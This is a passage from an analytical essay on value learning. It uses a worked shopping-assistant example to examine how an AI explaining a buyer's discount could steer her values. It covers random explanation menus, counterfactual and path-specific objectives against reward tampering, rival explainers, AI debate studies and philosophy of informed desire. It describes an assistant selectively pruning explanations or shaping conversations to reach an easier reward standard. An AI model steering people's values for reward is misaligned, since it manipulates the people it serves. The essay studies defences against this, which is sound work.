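The 55% figure came from a menu with one explanation of each kind. Suppose instead that the menu has five explanations, all true of the buyer, and that each one leaning towards "bias" leads to that verdict with probability 0.8, and each of the others with probability 0.3.

| Explanations leaning towards "bias" | Explanations leaning towards "preference" | Share of "bias" verdicts |
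|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | (4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | (2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | (1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 5 = 0.40 |

The draw is random in every row, but whoever writes the menu now makes the choice the assistant used to make. With a long enough menu, they can produce any result between 0.3 and 0.8.

The menu of explanations can be lopsided without anybody intending it. A developer who wants reputable explanations will probably consult the psychological literature, but the published list of biases favours errors that appear in many situations and have little to do with anyone's values, since those are the clearest examples of bias. The list includes several things that might have lowered the buyer's price, such as mood effects, contrast effects and the halo effect (letting one quality of a thing affect one's judgement of the others). No similar list exists of reasons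 people might have for caring about a vendor's manners, so honest research could easily produce four explanations on one side and only one on the other.

Requiring equal numbers of explanations on each side helps less than it seems to, because the developer would have to decide which way each one leans, and counting them is arbitrary. For example, "you were irritated", "you were tired" and "you were hungry" could count as three explanations or as one explanation about mood. If a menu of A and B lists the mood explanation in three versions, the share of "bias" verdicts rises from 55% to 67.5%.

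The assistant can also regain its influence by shaping the menu. If it writes the five explanations itself, it will make all of them lean towards the verdict it prefers, so the draw will make little difference. If the developer writes them but the assistant may strike out any that aren't true of a particular buyer, it can apply that test strictly to explanations for one verdict and leniently to those for the other. Removing two of the three "preference" explanations from the second menu in the table raises the share of "bias" verdicts from 50% to 63%.

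Moving the choice to a menu still helps because the developer makes the choice once, in writing, and outsiders can read the menu, test it and argue about it. Nobody could review choices made separately in millions of private conversations that way.

### Scoring the assistant by what she would have said

A developer can also remove the assistant's reason to steer by changing what counts as the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose instructions are in an envelope. If the agent must pursue the goal someone wrote there an hour ago, it can learn the goal but not change it. If it must pursue the goal that will be there in an hour, it can write one itself. A third option is to make it pursue the goal somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that wouldn't change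 its goal or help it learn what the goal is.

The general recipe starts from any learning process ρ and a fixed policy π, meaning a set way of behaving that the agent doesn't have to follow. For each possible environment μ, the designers ask what the agent would have learned had it followed π:

P(*R* | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(*h* | π, μ) × P(*R* | *h*, ρ)

The agent's actual behaviour does not appear on the right-hand side. The agent can look for evidence about μ, but it can't change the answer that goes with μ, so the process is uninfluenceable.

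In the vendor example, the environment includes how the buyer would respond to each explanation. Suppose there are three kinds of buyer.

| Share of buyers | Verdict after A | Verdict after B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | "Bias" | "Bias" |
| 50% | "Bias" | "Preference" |
| 20% | "Preference" | "Preference" |

Suppose the fixed policy is to give explanation B. The right standard is then "bias" for 30% of buyers, whatever the assistant actually tells them. If it gives A and a buyer says "bias", she belongs to one of the first two groups, and the chance that she would have said "bias" after B is 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%. If she says "preference", the chance is zero. The average is 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 0 = 30%, the same as if the assistant had given B, so giving A no longer makes the easier standard more likely.

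The assistant now has a mild reason to give B, because it would then know exactly which standard applies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for agents of this kind. Under its assumptions, the only reason such an agent could have to influence the reward function it receives is to make that function a better guide to what the reward function would have been under a safe policy.

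All of this depends on the choice of π. If the fixed policy were to give A, the right standard would be "bias" for 80% of buyers. In Armstrong and colleagues' career simulation, the second agent always aimed for the career the mother would have named, because its fixed policy was to walk three squares east, toward her. Walking west would have made the father the authority. If π is a random draw from a menu, the result still depends on the menu, but the assistant keeps a record that a buyer's answer depends on the explanation and doesn't treat one draw as final. For example, an even draw between A and B gives a buyer in the middle group a 50% probability for each standard.

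The assistant also has to predict answers that it will never hear, because once a buyer has heard about her irritation, nobody can find out what she would have said without knowing about it. Language models don't yet seem good at such predictions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared real people's responses to single arguments with eight models' judgements of whether those arguments would change somebody's mind. When the models answered as if they were the person, all eight agreed only slightly with the human responses. Some were too resistant to arguments and others too receptive, and all of them became more resistant when they judged as outside observers. The standard that an assistant assigns to a buyer could therefore depend on which of these models it uses and how it is prompted.

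If the assistant actually follows the fixed policy with a randomly chosen one in twenty buyers, the developer can compare what those buyers say with the assistant's predictions for the rest. That would correct the average prediction, but it couldn't confirm the prediction for any particular person.

### No credit for changing her mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, and they regard the counterfactual construction as a special case of it. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if someone acting deliberately could easily do harm by changing it. Political beliefs may be an example, and the buyer's view of her own discount certainly seems to be one. They propose letting the agent affect delicate things but giving it no credit for any reward it gains by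 doing so.

In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets it there late, for a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it still responds to what has actually happened.

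For the shopping assistant, the method compares each possible action, *a*, with a default, *ā*. It scores *a* by the reward that would follow if the buyer's view had developed as it would have under *ā*. If the default is explanation B, the buyer says "bias" with probability 0.3, and B scores 5.8, as before. A is scored with the same 0.3, so it also gets 5.8, minus 2 if it requires the tedious conversation. Holding that conversation therefore no longer raises the assistant's score.

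The two methods differ once a buyer has changed her mind. Under the counterfactual construction, her standard is still the one she would have reached under the fixed policy. Under a path-specific objective, the assistant starts each new decision from her current view, even if its own explanation produced that view. Starting from her current view respects changes made for good reasons, but it also makes accidental steering permanent.

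Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate what would have happened under the default. Designers can simulate a trustworthy policy, use a rule for how views normally drift, or freeze the person's current view by assuming it stays the same. Freezing is the simplest, but a buyer who has never thought about vendors' manners has no view to freeze.

Experiments alone can supply these estimates only for effects over a single step. The score for A depends on how the shopping would go with a buyer who received A but holds the opinion B would have given her. No such buyer exists, so designers have to rely on simulations or causal assumptions. They must also be able to observe people's opinions to some extent and decide which ones count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

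### Why steering continues without a motive

Both methods remove the assistant's reason for preferring one explanation, but it still has to give one. A and B are tied at 5.8 points each, so the assistant will choose between them out of habit.

In a simulation of recommender systems, Farquhar and colleagues found that users' tastes kept changing even when the system had no incentive to change them. Neural networks chose articles for ten types of user, and at regular intervals copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific objectives, which are designed to remove the incentive to change users' tastes, slowed the drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Some drift occurred even when the articles were chosen completely at random.

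Their method is safe only where the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions. An underdetermined value lacks this stability because the buyer has no prior view with which to resist influence.

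A motive unrelated to the verdict can also push the verdict in one direction. Suppose the assistant needs one sentence to explain irritation but five to explain the buyer's principles, and it loses a tenth of a point for every sentence she has to read. If A and B are otherwise tied, it will give everyone A because A is shorter, and eight in ten buyers will then disown their discount.

Randomizing and changing the reward therefore work better together. A random draw prevents habits and side effects from determining which explanation is picked from the menu, and changing the reward removes the assistant's reason to postpone conversations or remove explanations from the menu.

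### An explainer with nothing to gain

The developer could instead have one system explain the discount and collect the verdict, and another do the shopping. If the explainer's reward doesn't depend on how the shopping goes, its choice of explanation can no longer affect its reward through the shopping, which is what made A worth 8.8 and B worth 5.8. Nobody has to predict what the buyer would have said under other circumstances, either.

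The separation has to cover training and selection as well as the conversation. If a company tries several explainers and keeps the one whose customers later give the shopping assistant the best ratings, the choice of explanation depends on those ratings again. Suppose one explainer gives A 90% of the time and another gives it 20% of the time because of how each was trained. Then 75% of the first explainer's buyers and 40% of the second's will say "bias", and a company that compares ratings will choose the first without asking why the ratings are higher. The shopping assistant can have a similar effect if it decides which parts of the buyer's record the explainer sees.

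The explainer also needs a reward. If the reward depends on the buyer's rating of the explanation, the explainer has a reason to flatter her. Rewarding it for factual accuracy avoids this, but gives it no reason to choose one true explanation over another. And if the reward is the same whatever it does, it has no reason to work hard at finding the less obvious causes of her behaviour.

Economists have studied that last problem in people. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole about an employer who can't observe how much effort people put into gathering information and pays them according to the decision that results. The employer does better with two advocates who want opposite outcomes than with one unbiased investigator, because the advocates have a reason to look for information.

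### Rivals who supply facts

The developer might hire two explainers, paying one when the buyer says "bias" and the other when she says "preference". Theory suggests this can help when the explainers compete by investigating and reporting facts. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) finds that competition between persuaders with directly opposed interests typically reveals the full truth.

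The 100 buyers whose discounts the learner investigated show why. The discount was a bias for only 30 of them, but the learner's check on their taste ratings got 60 to say "bias", each with a probability of exactly 0.5 of having one. A rival could undo nearly all of that by proving that one particular buyer among the 60 has a bias. Only 29 of the other 59 then have one, so their probability falls to 0.49 and all 59 say "preference". The first explainer can respond by proving that the discount was a real preference for one of the 59, which leaves 29 in 58 and brings the probability back to 0.5. Each explainer keeps having a reason to reveal one more fact, until every buyer knows which group she is in and only the 30 with a bias disown their discounts.

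Competition doesn't always have this effect. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug works well for 20% of patients. Half of all patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish either full results about its own drug or nothing. If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of patients, and if both do, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither company publishes. If the companies could agree on a joint policy, patients would learn more.

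They say the failure occurred because neither company could test the other's drug. Competition is guaranteed not to leave people less informed than collusion would if and only if each competitor alone can reveal as much as all of them could together. A developer should therefore give both explainers access to the buyer's whole record, because the guarantee disappears if one may study only her moods and the other only her principles.

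Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the listener can take in everything without effort, so that no explainer can bury the other's findings under useless ones. People can't do this, and language models are very good at producing useless findings, so explanations would at least need a length limit. Gentzkow and Kamenica's result also assumes that explainers commit themselves at the same time. If they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal in reply. This seems not to have been a serious obstacle in the laboratory. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, had two competing senders reveal information in turn and in public, and found that they revealed more in total than a single sender did.

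### Rivals who supply interpretations

The theory changes when people already know the facts and rivals compete to interpret them. If people adopt the account that fits best, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume, each rival has to offer a better fit than the other. An account that fits very well also makes the facts unsurprising, so people have no reason to change their minds.

The buyer who paid rude vendors less at the market but not by email initially assigned a probability of 0.3 to "bias". A better-fitting explanation can change her view less.

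| Probability of her record under the account | Lowest possible belief in "bias" | Highest possible belief in "bias" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A single explainer only had to match the fit of her default account, 0.4, and so could raise her belief that she has a bias to 0.75. Rival explainers move down the table as they try to offer accounts that fit better than each other's. At the bottom, each tells her that her record was bound to look as it does whether or not she has a bias, so her belief returns to 0.3. Competition has protected her from the irritation account, but it has also stopped her from learning anything from her own behaviour. The explainer for "preference" wins because she leaned that way to begin with.

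An honest explainer has no advantage here. If the true account of her record is untidy and fits at 0.4, people will believe an invented one that fits at 0.7 instead. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that someone who wants people to believe the truth may often do better by telling them a false story that fits well and happens to lead to the right conclusion.

The economists' results therefore don't contradict each other. Rivals can expose facts that one of them would rather hide, such as how the buyer rated the chocolates, but they can't be relied on to interpret those facts correctly. And when her value is underdetermined, there is no hidden answer for competition to reveal.

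The rivals may also be unevenly matched. A developer would probably use the same language model for both sides, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. A model inclined to see the discount as a bias would then make a better case for "bias", even if it were rewarded equally for arguing either side.

### Do people judge better after hearing both sides?

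Researchers have tested debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with a single adviser, which they assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. After a debate between copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources, the share of correct judgements rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with one such copy acting as an adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

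Debate protected unsure people most. Among initially correct judgements made with low confidence, a single adviser reversed 41%, while a debate reversed 12%. A buyer who has just started to think about her discount is similarly unsure, so this is the best evidence that a second adviser would make her harder to steer.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends partly on how often that adviser argued for the truth. Going by Rahman and colleagues' figures, people reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. An adviser that argued for the truth in about 70% of cases would therefore have done as well as the debates, if people had trusted it as much.

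Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, report an experiment closer to that situation. They gave 192 people hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language, along with a model to consult. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done at least as well by copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues found no clear benefit from the two-sided arguments, but they used an old model, GPT-3.5, and gave each side only one turn.

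A newer experiment with stronger debaters was more favourable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technical developments that few of them would know, before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They barely changed among people who had a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after), though the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve. On later questions about a different aspect of the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance. People who were less confident at the start gained more.

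The same paper gives a reason not to have a model judge in the buyer's place. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, falling from 85.3% to 78.9%, and most models did not improve nearly as much as humans did.

In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, and being easily persuaded helped as long as the persuasion led towards that answer. Nobody can check the buyer's verdict against a known answer, but researchers could measure whether a debate makes her verdict depend less on who is explaining. They could give the two roles to different models, swap them, change who speaks last, and see whether the share of "bias" verdicts stays the same.

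Even a perfectly balanced contest would leave out the possibility that the buyer has no view yet. One explainer is rewarded only if she answers "bias" and the other only if she answers "preference", so neither will suggest it. The developer could add a third explainer to argue that she hasn't made up her mind, but would then have to decide how much to reward it.

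## Is there a neutral way to explain a bias?

A developer can use random draws or rival explainers to cope with slanted explanations, but would need neither if some explanation of the buyer's discount had no slant. Philosophers have looked for something similar since the nineteenth century. Many of them hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew the facts, so their theories need a way for her to learn the facts without also absorbing someone else's values.

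### The case for plain facts

People often want better things once they learn more, even if no one persuades them. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink a glass of liquid after learning that it is poison. Another person wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Full-information theories generalise from such cases. Norlin (1995) summarises them as the view that a person's good is, more or less, whatever she would choose if she fully understood her situation and the different lives open to her.

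The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave one of the most detailed versions in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy", although it needs no therapist. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt excluded anything else that might carry values into the result: another person's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods such as relaxation.

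A shopping assistant could follow most of these rules. It could avoid mentioning that eminent psychologists regard such discounts as errors, calling the discount a bias or a standard, thanking the buyer more warmly for one answer than for the other, or playing soothing music first. The buyer would go over the facts on several evenings when she was neither irritated nor hungry.

Brandt's process also leaves the explainer less to choose. As *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes it, the person represents to herself all the information that would have a specific effect on her desires, drawing on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. This would include all four true statements about the buyer's discount and any others that would make a difference, so the assistant could not gain by leaving one out. Since she represents the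 facts to herself, nobody else's tone of voice would influence her either.

The result of the explanation test depends on whether the buyer stands by the discount, while the result of Brandt's process depends on whether she still wants to give it. If she sincerely disowned the discount but could not stop wanting to pay rude people less, Brandt would count her desire as rational. He accepted this consequence for desires that people learn so firmly in childhood that no reflection can remove them. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because it would make a compulsive eater's desire rational even if the eater fully understood the danger. Sennett suggests that desires unaffected by facts may form a third class, neither rational nor irrational. A value learner would still have to ask the buyer what she thought of such a desire, and so choose how to ask.

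Some critics suspect that philosophers choose these ideal conditions to get the answers they already believe. David Enoch made this objection in 2005 by comparing desires to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch argued that someone who thinks desires determine what is good for a person has no similar reason to correct them.

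Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would clean the person's palate between samples, keep her equally hungry for each one and vary the order, and could also keep everyone involved from knowing which flavour was which. Each precaution has a good reason that doesn't depend on which flavour should win. Together they give the person a more accurate idea of what eating each flavour would be like, which is an ordinary fact. Sobel thinks informing someone's desires has the same purpose. A desire based on a false idea of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is.

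The buyer could settle part of her problem by tasting chocolates from both vendors without knowing which were which. If they tasted the same, she would learn that her irritation had given her a false idea of the rude vendor's chocolates. She could also check her suspicion that he sells stale stock. The assistant has good reason to tell her these facts whatever verdict they lead to.

But the blind tasting leaves out the vendor, and she has to decide whether he should count. The ice-cream tester can rinse away the taste of toothpaste because everyone agrees that toothpaste isn't part of the ice cream, but people disagree about whether a vendor's manners are part of what a customer buys. If they are, an accurate forecast would have to include how it feels to hand €8 to a man who has just insulted her, which partly depends on what she thinks about as she does it.

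### One fact, several forms

Velleman objected that a person has to represent a fact in some medium, such as words or images, and that different representations of the same fact can affect her desires differently. Brandt's theory therefore doesn't identify a single set of rational desires.

Suppose the assistant is reminding the buyer that the vendor was rude. It could write "the vendor insulted you" or play a recording of him shouting. Both would be accurate, but the recording might make her want to pay him nothing, while the sentence might make her think a stranger's bad mood is a poor reason to care about price. Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't help her choose between them, since neither contains any.

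Brandt might reply that she should use the more vivid one. But vividness favours facts that are easy to picture. A recording can show the insult, but it is hard to show as vividly that the insult left the chocolates unchanged. If the assistant played the recording and then wrote that the chocolates were identical, it would include both facts but not give them equal force.

Repetition creates a similar problem. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt confuses psychological conditioning with rational deliberation, so his method separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. A buyer who reflected on her irritation every morning for a month might stop wanting the discount because she had come to associate it with a tedious exercise, even though that association gives her no reason to stop wanting it.

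It is also unclear how much plain facts can do. Brandt based his claim that they change desires partly on research into actual therapies, which combine facts with other influences. Sennett argues that Brandt was not entitled to separate the facts from those influences. If patients changed after a therapist they trusted explained the facts, we don't know how many would have changed from the facts alone. An AI that seems to know everything about the buyer's shopping may have a therapist's prestige even if it doesn't claim any.

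Brandt later listed seven defects that reflection on the facts can reveal in a preference. An abstract of his essay appears in *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998). The preference may result from:

- an inadequate representation of the facts
- a temporary motivational state
- generalising from abnormal cases
- overlooking unpleasant facts about its object
- failing to make a distinction
- suggestions by teachers
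- a false or unjustified belief

An explainer could truthfully trace the discount to the buyer's bad mood or to her upbringing, and use this list to present either one as a defect. Her irritation was temporary, and her dislike of rewarding rude people probably owes something to her parents and teachers, as does almost everything else that people value. Brandt thought such an origin made a preference irrational only if reflecting on the defect would change the preference. But Velleman's objection applies here too, because whether her preference changes may depend on how she represents her upbringing to herself.

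### All the facts at once

Brandt's method avoids selection by including every relevant fact. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind such theories as a "birds-eye point of view". From there, a person would be fully informed about all her possible lives and take in the perspective she would have in each.

Sobel, Velleman, Rosati and Loeb have all questioned whether anyone could be informed in this way. Some information is available only to people who lack other information, as in Sobel's example of a first kiss. Someone might want to know what each of her possible first kisses would be like, but after experiencing a few she could no longer experience another as a person who had never kissed anyone.

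The buyer is in this position on a small scale, since she can't hear about both her irritation and her principles first. "Fully informed" may therefore describe many different states of mind, depending on the order in which she learned the facts, and just ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

Even if someone could take in everything, it isn't obvious that she should trust the person she would become. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's earlier argument that the limitations removed by full information are fundamental to how we come to value things at all. Murphy also describes Rosati's objection that the desires of this hypothetical self would lack authority over the actual person. According to Norlin, Rosati held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about.

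One response, from the philosopher Peter Railton, is to treat the informed self as an adviser and ask what it would want the actual person to want, not what it would want for itself. This avoids some odd results, since a fully informed buyer would have no use for a blind tasting but could still recommend one to her ignorant self. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, also defends full-information theories. Rosati had argued that they can't properly address what kind of person to be, because someone's ideals may conflict with her current motives. Beaulieu counts personal ideals among those motives, so if the buyer wanted to become more patient with strangers, her adviser would take that into account. But neither reply helps her if she has no ideal that bears on the discount and her advisers would disagree depending on the order in which they learned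 the facts.

Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't forever aim to approximate the selves they would become in ideal conditions. They have to create themselves actively, often here and now. If one possible informed version of the buyer would keep the discount and another would drop it, she can't settle whether to keep it by deferring to her informed self. She would first have to decide which version to trust, and that would mean deciding what she thinks about the discount.

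These arguments are a bigger problem for theories about whole lives than for a question about chocolate. The buyer can keep four short statements in mind at once and reread them in any order until the order stops mattering, so she may come close enough to full information for this question. Velleman's objection is harder to answer, because it applies to a single fact as much as to a million.

### Values that people work out when asked

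The philosophers' arguments so far have concerned desires that already exist. In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people already have an answer when a researcher asks what they value. He contrasted two assumptions. The first is that people have articulated values, so they can answer almost any clear question. The second is that they have only a few basic values and must work out what those imply for a new question.

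The two assumptions call for opposite precautions. If the buyer already has an articulated view of rude vendors, the assistant should say as little as possible, because anything it adds could disturb her answer. If she has only basic values, such as fairness and thrift, a brief question may get a hasty answer based on whichever value comes to mind first. She needs help seeing what is at stake, even though that help may influence her. So a method that is neutral for the first kind of buyer could serve the second badly.

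Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have articulated values on issues that were familiar, important to them and publicly discussed. The buyer has eaten plenty of chocolate, so she probably knows what she likes. She has also met plenty of rude people, but she may never have considered how manners should affect a price, and people rarely discuss it.

In 1990, Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler used an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate different views of preference. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. They thought the evidence on choices best fitted the third umpire's view. People often construct their preferences while answering, so the method of asking helps produce them.

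If the buyer constructs her view of the discount during the explanation test, she constructs it partly from the explanation. If the explanation added nothing, she would have less to go on but would still base her answer on something, perhaps the last vendor she met. A constructed view need not be arbitrary, though. Her basic values probably rule out paying more because of two random digits, however well anyone defends it, but they don't settle whether she should pay a rude man less.

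### The word "bias"

The assistant can influence the answer before it explains anything. When it calls the buyer's discount a bias or a preference, it has already said whether the discount is a mistake.

Replacing "bias" with a milder noun, such as "pattern", may not make an explanation neutral, because the rest of the sentence can carry the same judgement. "You pay rude vendors €4 less" treats the polite vendor's price as normal, and "you pay polite vendors €4 more" does the reverse. The assistant could avoid treating either price as normal by saying "you pay polite vendors €10 and rude vendors €6".

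Asking for an explanation is also a hint, because people usually ask why something happened when they find it odd. Nobody asks the buyer why she pays more for chocolates that taste better. If the assistant asks about the discount, she may reasonably infer that the discount needs defending. The assistant could weaken this hint by asking about many of her habits, including ones that nobody doubts, so that she learns less about its opinion from each question.

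### Unavoidable and deliberate influence

If every way of asking has some effect, a developer may conclude that steering is nothing to worry about. A similar argument appears in the debate about nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any options. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the example of a cafeteria director who has to put the food in some order. The order affects what people eat. They argued that since she can't avoid influencing people, she may as well choose the order that makes them better off by their own judgment.

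Critics reply that the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse influencing people deliberately. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that even if something always shapes people's choices, it still matters whether another person shapes them on purpose.

The assistant must present the buyer's discount in some way, and saying nothing would leave her with whatever impression she already had. But the assistant doesn't have to choose the presentation itself, or choose it for the verdict it would produce. A presentation picked at random would also influence her, but nobody would have aimed that influence at her. Developers can't eliminate influence, but that doesn't justify letting an assistant exploit it.

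Thaler and Sunstein's standard is also hard to apply to value learning. The cafeteria director can ask whether diners are glad, by their own standards, that she put the fruit first. The assistant is trying to learn the buyer's standards, and its explanation may change them. The buyer may be glad to save money at the rude vendor's stall after hearing about her irritation, or glad to avoid him after hearing about her principles. She would approve of either explanation afterwards, so her approval can't show which one the assistant should have given. Sunstein acknowledged in 2018 that when people's later preferences depend on the nudge, the standard doesn't identify a unique best choice.

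### Approximating neutrality

A middle position is that perfect neutrality is impossible but some presentations come closer to it than others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend this view for political questions in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others.

One argument against perfect neutrality is that the ideal itself favours certain values, such as tolerance. Another is that the middle of the political spectrum is also a political position, so moving there isn't neutral. Taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. People also can't easily verify neutrality, because an action's consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know another person's intentions. Language models also learn from slanted data, and because their answers vary, a model that was neutral on average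 could still be biased in a particular conversation.

Most of these arguments also apply to the discount. A verdict that half of it is a bias would be one more answer, and the buyer might disagree with it. If the assistant says nothing, she will probably go with whatever her friends or the last article she read suggested. However, an AI's intentions may be easier to check than a politician's, since a developer can at least find out whether the AI's reward depends on the verdict.

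Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think neutrality is worth pursuing. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it. Three present all reasonable views or label the bias in an answer or a system, so they rely on balance or disclosure. The table applies the other five to the shopping assistant.

| Approximation | What the assistant would do | What could go wrong |
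|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to explain the discount | The buyer may keep a mistake she would have wanted to correct |
| Avoidance | Give related information without explaining it | The information may suggest an answer |
| Uniform neutrality | Explain the same facts in the same way to every buyer | The common explanation may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | Match the buyer's own outlook | She may have no outlook on this question to match |
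| Neutrality through diversity | Be one of many assistants with different slants | She may consult only one of them |

An assistant that avoids a question by stating a related fact may still seem to take a side. Fisher and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and is told that the current share is 30%, which may seem to endorse that figure. Likewise, if the assistant told the buyer that most customers pay rude vendors less, she might take it as reassurance.

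They also doubt that more neutrality is always better. A model that treated every view alike might have to include poor information, and presenting opposing views equally can make a weak one look respectable. For example, an assistant would not help a buyer by respectfully defending the idea of paying whatever price two random digits suggest.

One way to measure how neutral explanations are is to check how much buyers' verdicts depend on which one they get. After the explanation about irritation, 80% of buyers said "bias", compared with 30% after the one about principles, a gap of 50 points. Suppose the developer wrote two fuller explanations, each covering both causes, and 58% said "bias" after one and 52% after the other. The choice between these two would matter much less, and the developer could find this out without knowing what any buyer really values.

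A small gap isn't enough to show that the explanations are neutral, though. Two explanations that both dwelt on irritation might produce results of 80% and 79% because they shared a slant. The developer would have to include explanations written by people who disagree about the discount, and even then could never be sure that another explanation wouldn't produce a different result.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

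People who disagree about whether an explanation can be neutral may mean different things by "neutral". An explanation might be neutral because it has no effect on the listener's verdict, because the explainer favours neither verdict, or because people on both sides accept it as fair. Whether neutrality is possible also depends on whether the person hearing the explanation already has a settled view.

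| Meaning of "neutral" | If the buyer has a settled view | If she has none |
|---|---|---|
| Her verdict doesn't depend on which true explanation she gets | Possible | Ruled out |
| The explainer favours neither verdict | Possible | Possible |
| People on both sides accept the explanation | Often possible | Often possible, but it may still decide her verdict |

A sensible test of neutrality is whether a person would reach the same verdict whichever true explanation she got. Requiring an explanation to have no effect on any verdict would make it useless, because it could never help anyone notice a mistake. Velleman's argument shows that nothing guarantees the same verdict, but not that it never happens. Someone who is certain that random digits shouldn't affect her prices will probably say so whether she reads a sentence about anchoring or watches a film about it. If her value is underdetermined,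 some choice of wording will always affect her verdict.

The explanation could affect individual buyers without changing the average. In the Osnabrück gambling experiment, the total hardly changed because switches in opposite directions cancelled out.

In the second sense, an explanation is neutral if the explainer favours neither verdict. The arguments about media, full information and constructed values don't rule this out, because they concern what an explanation does to the listener. A tester can run the ice-cream test without wanting any flavour to win. Similarly, a developer can choose explanations at random or make sure that the explainer gains nothing from the verdict. But an explainer with no motive could still slant its explanations out of habit, so favouring neither verdict has to mean more than that.

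Neutrality can't mean shifting answers equally in both directions unless there is a baseline to measure the shifts from. If 45% of buyers would say "bias" with no explanation, the explanation about irritation raises the figure by 35 points, to 80%, and the one about principles lowers it by 15, to 30%. Giving the first to 30% of buyers and the second to 70% would keep the average at 45%, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Giving each to half of them would produce 55%. Calling the first mixture neutral assumes that the answers given without an explanation are the right baseline, but the wording of the question influenced those answers too. As in the 1948 survey about foreign reporters, there may be no undistorted answer to start from.

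The third meaning is the most practical, because a developer can test it in advance. People who see the discount as a bias and people who see it as a preference could read a draft and object to anything they considered unfair. They might agree on a text that gave both prices, the result of a blind tasting and what the vendor said. Fisher and colleagues point out that the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that free societies will always contain conflicting but reasonable views, deliberately left "reasonable" vague. The developer would therefore have to decide whose objections count. For example, someone who thinks manners are irrelevant to prices may object to any mention of what the vendor said.

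Even if both groups agree that an explanation is fair, that isn't evidence of how it affects readers. They might approve a draft that leads 70% of undecided buyers to say "bias", especially if nobody had measured the draft's effect. Both groups already have views, so it is hard for them to notice what would sway someone who has none.

### What steering distorts when there was no answer to find
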